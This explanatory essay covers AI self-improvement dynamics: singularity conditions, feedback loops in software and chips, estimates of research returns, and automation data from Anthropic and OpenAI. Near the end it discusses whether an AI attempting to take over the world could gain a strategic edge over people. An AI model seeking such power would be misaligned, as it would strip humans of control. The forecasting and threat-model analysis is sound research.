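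Suppose that the time for one round, called the generation time, never changes, and that each round adds the square of A's current value to A. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after four rounds it is above three million. A grows extremely fast, but it is finite after any number of rounds. In the continuous version of this rule, A would become infinite halfway through the first round.

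Ord's Singularity Theorem states when growth that comes in rounds can become infinite in a finite time. The rounds must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time, and their gains must add up to an unlimited total. Meeting one condition by a huge margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

For A to become infinite in a finite time, which Ord calls singular growth, the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit to it. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. Singular growth therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on getting more out of each one.

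In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. In his example, AI takes over the job of making computers faster. The AI runs on those computers, so each time their speed doubles, it does the next stage of research in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

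Real chips would not follow this pattern for long, because each generation has taken more labour and capital than the last, and a factory needs time to adopt a new process. Software rounds are shorter, but some of their steps are also hard to speed up. Forethought hopes that more efficient algorithms will shorten training runs as the loop proceeds, while Ord expects this to help only up to a point. A developer might need only seconds to improve a model's scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But the gains from better scaffolding are limited if the model itself stays the same.

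Ord's correction doesn't change the test for acceleration. If the gain per round grows faster than A itself, progress is still faster than exponential, even with rounds of fixed length. It also doesn't mean that rapid AI progress is safe. If AI made everything happen ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, even though the shape of the curve hadn't changed.

The correction does change the likely course of an explosion, which Ord divides into phases. At first people do nearly all the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential. Finally AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

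Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 50% better. If a round takes a year, AI improves by 50% annually. If rounds shrink to a month, it improves about 130-fold annually. The growth rate rises while the rounds are shrinking. Once they stay at a month, it remains very high but stops rising. AI's intelligence might plateau far below the highest possible level, because AI could run out of useful training data or reach the limits of what neural networks can do.

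*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds that the length of a development cycle limits acceleration. Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Here it compares how much a small gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder that gain makes further progress. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next, but each cycle can multiply them by no more than that number. If it is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain grows by at most 20% every six months, no matter how much staff or computing power the developer adds.

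In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop can sustain itself, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look ordinary for some time. Ord similarly warns that if AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but wouldn't show that it was heading for a singularity. Generation times would be more informative, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report them.

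### Software, chips and factories

The equations so far hold computing power constant, which is reasonable for a few months but not for a decade. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two further loops that would increase computing power. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the better chips run more capable AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the materials to building the factories.

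The software loop is likely to come first, because AI developers have access to their own data and procedures and the work needs no machinery except computers. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on to each other, and chip production would also need advanced robots. The loops would then build on each other to produce three kinds of explosion. In the table, an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

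| Explosion | What AI has to automate | Longest delay in the loop | Forethought's odds that progress would accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to make new chips | About 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
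| Full-stack | Research and all the work of making chips | Years to build factories | About 90% | 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 using all the sun's energy |

The odds assume full automation and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They are rough judgements, based partly on software estimates that range from well below the threshold to well above it. The odds of a full-stack explosion are high because, with enough raw materials, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots' design makes output more than double.

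The slower loops matter most if the software loop fizzles. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and chip technology and production later start a second, more gradual acceleration. In another, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, and growth begins at about the pace of the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast only after robots have taken over chip production.

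Where an explosion happens also affects who could control it. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres. An AI-technology explosion would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have essential parts of the chip industry, and a full-stack explosion might favour countries with a lot of heavy industry, such as China. A single developer would find it much harder to keep either of the last two kinds to itself.

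Several feedback loops can together make growth explosive even if each is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help AI researchers, and better AI helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

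In a related model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths add up. If software alone has an r of 0.8, progress fizzles out. But if the income from better AI buys enough additional chips and data to contribute another 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The same can happen when the additional income goes to a single AI company, as long as it can buy more chips without driving up their price.

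Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity within six years. In a column for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they add that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have historically diminished more slowly in hardware.

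These figures show that explosive growth is possible under fairly modest assumptions, but they are weak evidence about when it might happen. The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks from work that only people can do. The model that produces the singularity also leaves out generation times, so Ord's objection applies to it. According to the column, an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

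Loops can combine across companies as well as across industries. Burtsev considers AI developers that learn from one another's papers, software and former employees. Suppose there are two, and each gain at one leads to an average of 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so progress in the industry can sustain itself. Secrecy between rivals might then stop the acceleration, whereas merging them into one project might preserve it.

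### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

All these loops weaken if AI improves only some of the necessary steps. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, for a total of 100. If AI makes the second process ten times more efficient, it needs only 5 units and the total falls to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times more efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement to the second process lowers the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can't quite double while the first process still uses 50 units, however efficient the second becomes.

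Cunningham and colleagues write this as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, because 1/A₂ is half of 1/A. After A₂ has risen tenfold, 1/A₂ is only 9% of 1/A, so another 1% improvement adds less than 0.1%. The feedback from better AI to further improvement weakens at the same rate. A loop that was strong enough to accelerate progress can therefore become too weak to do so, even though AI is still getting better at the part of the work it can do.

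The result is a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely, since AI will be better at some kinds of research than at others. It should help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new network design takes much more effort. Some of the easily checked tasks also have limited room for improvement. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, it can gain at most a factor of two.

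Progress could speed up again after a spurt if AI starts to improve the process that was holding everything back, or if a new scientific idea makes further improvements easier to find. In Burtsev's model, a spurt ends when research within one approach to AI becomes too difficult, but a major discovery could open up another approach and start another spurt. Progress would then come in a series of spurts with slower periods between them.

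Progress could be limited by human judgement as well as by computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Jones's equation obscures the role of judgement because it treats research as a single quantity that any researcher can supply. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help much if none of them can do the most important part of the work.

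Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. If every task is strictly necessary, and all the staff move to the remaining 10%, research can go at most ten times faster. Greater efficiency can't raise that limit. Greater capability can, but it isn't enough on its own because it spreads the same chips over more tasks.

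In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1 for efficiency and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. The required speed depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. It is 0 if every task is strictly necessary and rises as tasks become easier to substitute. In the accelerating case above, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, if σ were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would have to automate at least a quarter of the tasks still left to people.

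Progress can accelerate in Tadepalli's model even though AI never takes over every task. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, since the loop still slows down if r is below 1. Davidson and colleagues agree with Tadepalli that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

An acceleration might also stay narrow, because the software loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a world in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but economic output does not, perhaps because there isn't enough good data to train AI for other kinds of work. Ord similarly argues that, even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain poor at tasks where no program can score the answer. For example, an AI that could cut the cost of training its successor every week might still be unable to design a test of AI that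 METR's staff would find useful.

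## How strong is the self-improvement loop in 2026?

Past research suggests that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 in AI, which would be enough for progress to keep accelerating once AI did all the research. But a calculation based on how much AI has helped researchers since early 2025 implies that the present loop has only a little over half the strength needed for that. The results could both be right, because r describes research without people, while the calculation describes AI working alongside them. Both depend on data with large gaps.

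### What past research implies about r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error). They wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, and measured results using earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. They then found the values of λ and β in Jones's equation that best fitted both sets of figures.

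In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields began at about 0.7 and 0.4, so the data there are compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind language models. This distorts r if the missing work grew at a different rate. Suppose efficiency doubled six times while the number of language papers doubled four times, which makes r 1.5. If all the relevant research doubled only three times, the true r would be 2.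 Ho and Whitfill suspect that estimates based on language papers are too low in this way, because staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

The figures for efficiency are weak too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they assumed steady progress. Progress may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

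The exponents behind these estimates are harder to believe than their ratio. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the speedup below two times. Ho and Whitfill accept that such values are unrealistic but hope the ratio is more reliable.

But the speed of an explosion depends on the exponents themselves. Chan and colleagues use the averages to calculate that, with AI doing all the research and no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Halving both exponents would leave r the same, but the same speed-up would take more than two and a half years.

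The estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from more chips. Staff and computing power grew together in the years the estimates cover, and some algorithms, including the transformer, improve large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that pre-training efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If computing power stopped growing, as it more or less would in a fast software explosion, r would probably be lower than in the past. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after pre-training, such as better scaffolding, and including these could raise r.

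Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. About two thirds of OpenAI's research spending went to computing power and a third to staff. Weighted by those shares, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r comes out just below 1. This method ignores the outside research that OpenAI drew on.

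The division of spending also leads to a much larger correction. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises total effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r should then shrink to a third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop fizzles out. So the high estimates imply acceleration only if AI researchers can keep making discoveries without many more chips for experiments.

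### What each improvement adds today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people are still part of it. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to raise research effort enough to produce another doubling. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

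To see how close AI has come, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that it quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half, so the next improvement is smaller than the last.

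The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Even a true fourfold gain in people's work would raise total research effort less than fourfold, because research also uses computing power.

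But the 15% threshold may be too high as well. One of the newer estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be more than enough. Inputs have probably grown faster too, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders rose 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research, so the return on research effort is uncertain.

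An average can also understate recent gains. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added about 19%. That extreme case is unlikely, but Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to contribute more than the one before. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period than that it was still too weak at the end.

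The loop could get stronger even if r stayed the same. When AI does all the research, research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. At present, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half at most, because people still choose the projects, direct the AI and check its work. Full automation would bring the loop exactly to the threshold if r is 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and past it if r is 1.2.

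The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if AI could match human experts at the running cost of today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the number an AI uses to do a day of one researcher's work.

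### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how far AI has taken over their own research, Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Many of the figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results.

| Company and measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
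| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, against a few per cent before February 2025 | Who decided what to build, and whether it helped |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Quality, since AI may use more lines for the same job |
| Anthropic: speed-up that Claude achieves on code for training a small model | From about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | The choice of goal, which people made in advance |
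| OpenAI: working time of AI agents | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work by mid-August 2026 | How much an agent achieves in an hour |
| OpenAI: spending on AI by the median researcher | More than $600 a day at public prices | The benefit of what the money bought |
| OpenAI: experiments per researcher who runs them | A record in August 2026 | The effect of having more chips |

Anthropic's experience shows how activity can grow faster than progress. Once Claude was writing most of the code, review became the new bottleneck because people could not keep up. Staff also had far more new ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

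The fourfold estimate of output comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, compared with having no AI at all. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so that extra work of little value wouldn't count. The median answer was about four. Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the comparison and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The sample was still larger than the one for the earlier Opus 4.6 model, whose risk Anthropic had judged mainly from a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

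Even if we knew exactly how much more productive staff had become, we still wouldn't know how much faster AI itself was improving. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain in staff productivity, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. The figures differ so much because nobody knows much about what limits research once people work faster. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which fits Redwood's guess better unless staff productivity had risen enormously since the spring.

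In September, Anthropic published a more systematic measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 1% of the company's AI research and development in March, according to Chan and colleagues, and about a quarter by August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. An AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

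*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people and AI had shared each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with people. None of the work reached the top of the scale, where AI works with no human involvement.

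A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it doesn't mean research sped up by a similar factor. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. Claude's help with the other tasks adds to that, but the measure doesn't show how much. Another weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work, so errors of judgement that the copies share would go unnoticed.

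The remaining human work is largely deciding what to do next, and Anthropic tested Claude on that too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

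The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so those results do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. But the test covered only single steps within an investigation that a person had already chosen to begin.

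AI has done better in research with a clear target. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

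But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI's unaided work on algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. An agent that makes large gains on a problem with a fixed score may therefore contribute much less to the next major model.

OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. Agents did much more coding, troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs than at the start of the year, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed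 someone to step in at least once. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies choose which figures to publish and have reason to impress investors with the speed of their research, though they may not welcome all the attention. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements from within the company. For now, trends within one company are more trustworthy than comparisons between the two, because they count tasks and staff differently.

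### Could AI researchers run out of computing power?

Developers use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with the other 10% going to the final training of its models. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would have many more ideas to test with the same number of chips.

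More researchers might make up for this by planning experiments more carefully. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether AI companies can replace computing power with research labour by looking at how they respond when the relative price of the two changes. A company that shifts heavily towards computing power whenever it becomes cheaper can evidently use one in place of the other, while a company that keeps buying both in much the same proportions probably needs them together.

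The result depended on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company's computing power for experiments grows tenfold, and so does the computing power needed to train a leading model. If small experiments are still informative, the company can run ten times as many. But if every useful experiment needs, say, a hundredth of the computing power used to train a leading model, the company can run no more than before.

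According to Ho and Whitfill's summary of the findings, labour and computing power can replace each other under the first assumption, so a software explosion remains possible. Under the second, more of one is nearly useless without more of the other, and a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion however high r was. Better algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves because, as Chan and colleagues explain, they make experiments and the training of leading models more efficient in the same proportion.

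There is evidence for both assumptions. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from experiments on very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But an idea that helps only at a large scale may look unpromising in a small experiment. For example, tests on small models alone could have made the transformer look like a modest improvement.

OpenAI's report suggests indirectly that chips are already in short supply. In August 2026, new security restrictions led the company to cut the chips it allotted to work on its Astra models by 59% in one week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one research use of computing power, researchers put it to others. They evidently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, which suggests that more chips would speed up research. But this doesn't show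 how much progress additional AI researchers could make without more chips.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would settle more than further analysis of past data. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and see how many useful improvements each team finds. This would be expensive, particularly if the improvements had to work in the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human teams with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff would help little without more computing power, the high estimates of r are a poor guide to what would happen after full automation.

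### How soon might the loop sustain itself?

Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*. The group's breadth gives its judgement some weight. But its judgement about the threshold relies on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for the 9% figure.

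Chan and colleagues have separate reasons to expect more automation. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months. Surprisingly, though, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tests, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Even after AI can do the researchers' work, long training runs and a shortage of suitable data could slow progress.

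Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would become three times faster by 2029. Forecasters with strong records put the chance at 8%. Both groups answered before most of the rise in automation at Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

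Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, whereas the METR study was about how fast progress would become. An AI that did everything today's researchers do could build its successor unaided and still not triple the pace of progress, if it had to wait for chips to run its experiments.

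## Do the returns to greater intelligence diminish?

Even if AI becomes able to build ever more intelligent successors, those successors may not be able to do much more in the world. That depends on the returns to intelligence, which are separate from the returns to research effort that drive self-improvement. If the returns to intelligence diminish quickly, a developer could own by far the most intelligent AI and have only slightly more power than its rivals.

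In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing a term from economics for the gain from adding one more unit of something. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is zero.

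In his essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts they would transform the world within days, but he also doubts they would add little. He lists five things that could hold them back.

| Limit | Example | How AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Invent laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments |
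| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few results to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Chaos and complexity | Nobody can predict the paths of three orbiting bodies far ahead | Forecast very slightly further |
| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials | Make trials cheaper, or less necessary |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

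### How much time can faster thinking save?

Suppose a research project takes people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If an AI thought ten times as fast as people, it would finish in five and a half years. If it thought a hundred times as fast, it would finish in just over five. The first tenfold gain saves four and a half years, but the second saves only about five months, because the experiments take five years however fast the AI thinks.

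Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole project becomes when only part of it speeds up. If thinking takes up a share f of the project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If thinking takes up half the time, the project speeds up by less than a factor of two, however fast the thinking becomes.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to Amodei's prediction that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, science can speed up at most tenfold, which matches the prediction. This is weak support for the prediction, because the 90% is an assumption and science would reach the tenfold limit only if routine work took no time. If routine work went ten times faster, which the paper describes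 as plausible, science as a whole would go only 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take 19 years.

Amdahl's law limits how soon a project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. If a hundred drugs each need five years of experiments, enough laboratories could test all of them in the same five years. Amodei is therefore open to the idea that biology could advance a thousand years in five to ten, though he is very sceptical that it could advance a hundred years in one.

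He bases this on how biology has advanced. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, and the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The delay suggests that biologists missed an opportunity, although this is much easier to see in hindsight. An AI in the 1980s would have had to pick CRISPR from many other curiosities about bacteria, and then test its ideas in a laboratory.

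The limits can also change over time. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were holding research back, leaving them idle overnight would be wasteful, so the shortage must be of researchers' time. Observatories and particle accelerators, in contrast, schedule every minute. Once AI had made thinking abundant, laboratories could run all night and money would go into faster instruments. But instruments take much longer to build than software takes to write, so returns to intelligence could be low for several years and then rise.

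### Does intelligence help with long-range strategy?

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by twenty.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that predicting events in business and politics is like forecasting the weather. Elaborate weather models do much better than simple rules over days or weeks, but further ahead they do little better than the seasonal average. A company's fortunes over ten years depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict, so beyond some point a brilliant strategist can't predict the outcome any better than a competent one.

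Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but it takes ten years to find out whether a ten-year strategy works. Barak and Edelman imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another in which a human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. If intelligence helps least with long-range planning, the first firm has little advantage over the second, and an AI trying to take over the world would have little advantage over people with AI tools.

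Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged only 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests intelligence may matter more in bigger jobs. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a far more intelligent system could do.

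Barak and Edelman also expected that AI would be hard to train for long tasks. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI gets through ten steps about 35% of the time but fifty steps only 0.5% of the time, so it has few successes to learn from. This has been less of an obstacle than they expected. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven much of AI's progress on tasks whose answers a program can check. Still, a software task that takes a person a day is very different from a ten-year strategy.

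A reader objected that an AI would need only one successful strategy to gain an advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none could work. Responding well to events also doesn't require predicting them far in advance. A sailor who can't forecast the wind a month ahead can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every hour. Similarly, an AI that noticed changes sooner and responded better could steadily gain an advantage without a detailed plan.

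An AI might not need to be a better strategist to gain power. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may excel at hacking, developing technology and producing goods, all of which bring power, but they argue that people will have AI for these tasks too. That is reassuring only if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attacker's.

### What explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns to intelligence are high. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, though they also work differently, and humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest improvement in brains made humans so much more powerful, a similar improvement beyond the human level might bring another large gain in power.

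He argues that the growth of the human brain shows that extra thinking remained useful. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, evolution would favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on electricity after buying more efficient bulbs. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew and used more energy.

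Evolution selects for surviving children, not power over the world. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Human brains also seem to have stopped growing, since Neanderthals may have had larger ones than modern people. So the returns to intelligence may have levelled off when measured in surviving children, whether or not they have by other measures.

Barak and Edelman attribute the gap between humans and chimpanzees mainly to culture, because humans are much better at passing on what they learn. In their view, Isaac Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was smarter. People developed modern science and industry with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. If language made the difference, it was a one-time gain that an AI wouldn't repeat by having a better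 brain.

Yudkowsky replies that culture also depends on individual intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that humans have already gained most of what communication can offer, since the printing press brought large benefits long after people had invented writing. AIs that could copy entire skills to one another might gain much more from communication.

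Barak and Edelman also compare humans to computers, because any computer above a certain level of complexity can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Above that level, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of each part. Yudkowsky answers that someone who could never learn linear algebra could, with unlimited time, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on paper. That person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, and nobody has unlimited time.

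Intelligence and culture multiply each other's effects, so the gap can't be divided into a share due to each. It makes more sense to ask what happens when one changes and the other stays the same. History shows that culture can increase human power enormously with no improvement in brains. It is harder to find cases where intelligence changes and culture doesn't, and the closest are differences between people. Von Neumann did far more science than an average person, but his advantage in power was much smaller.

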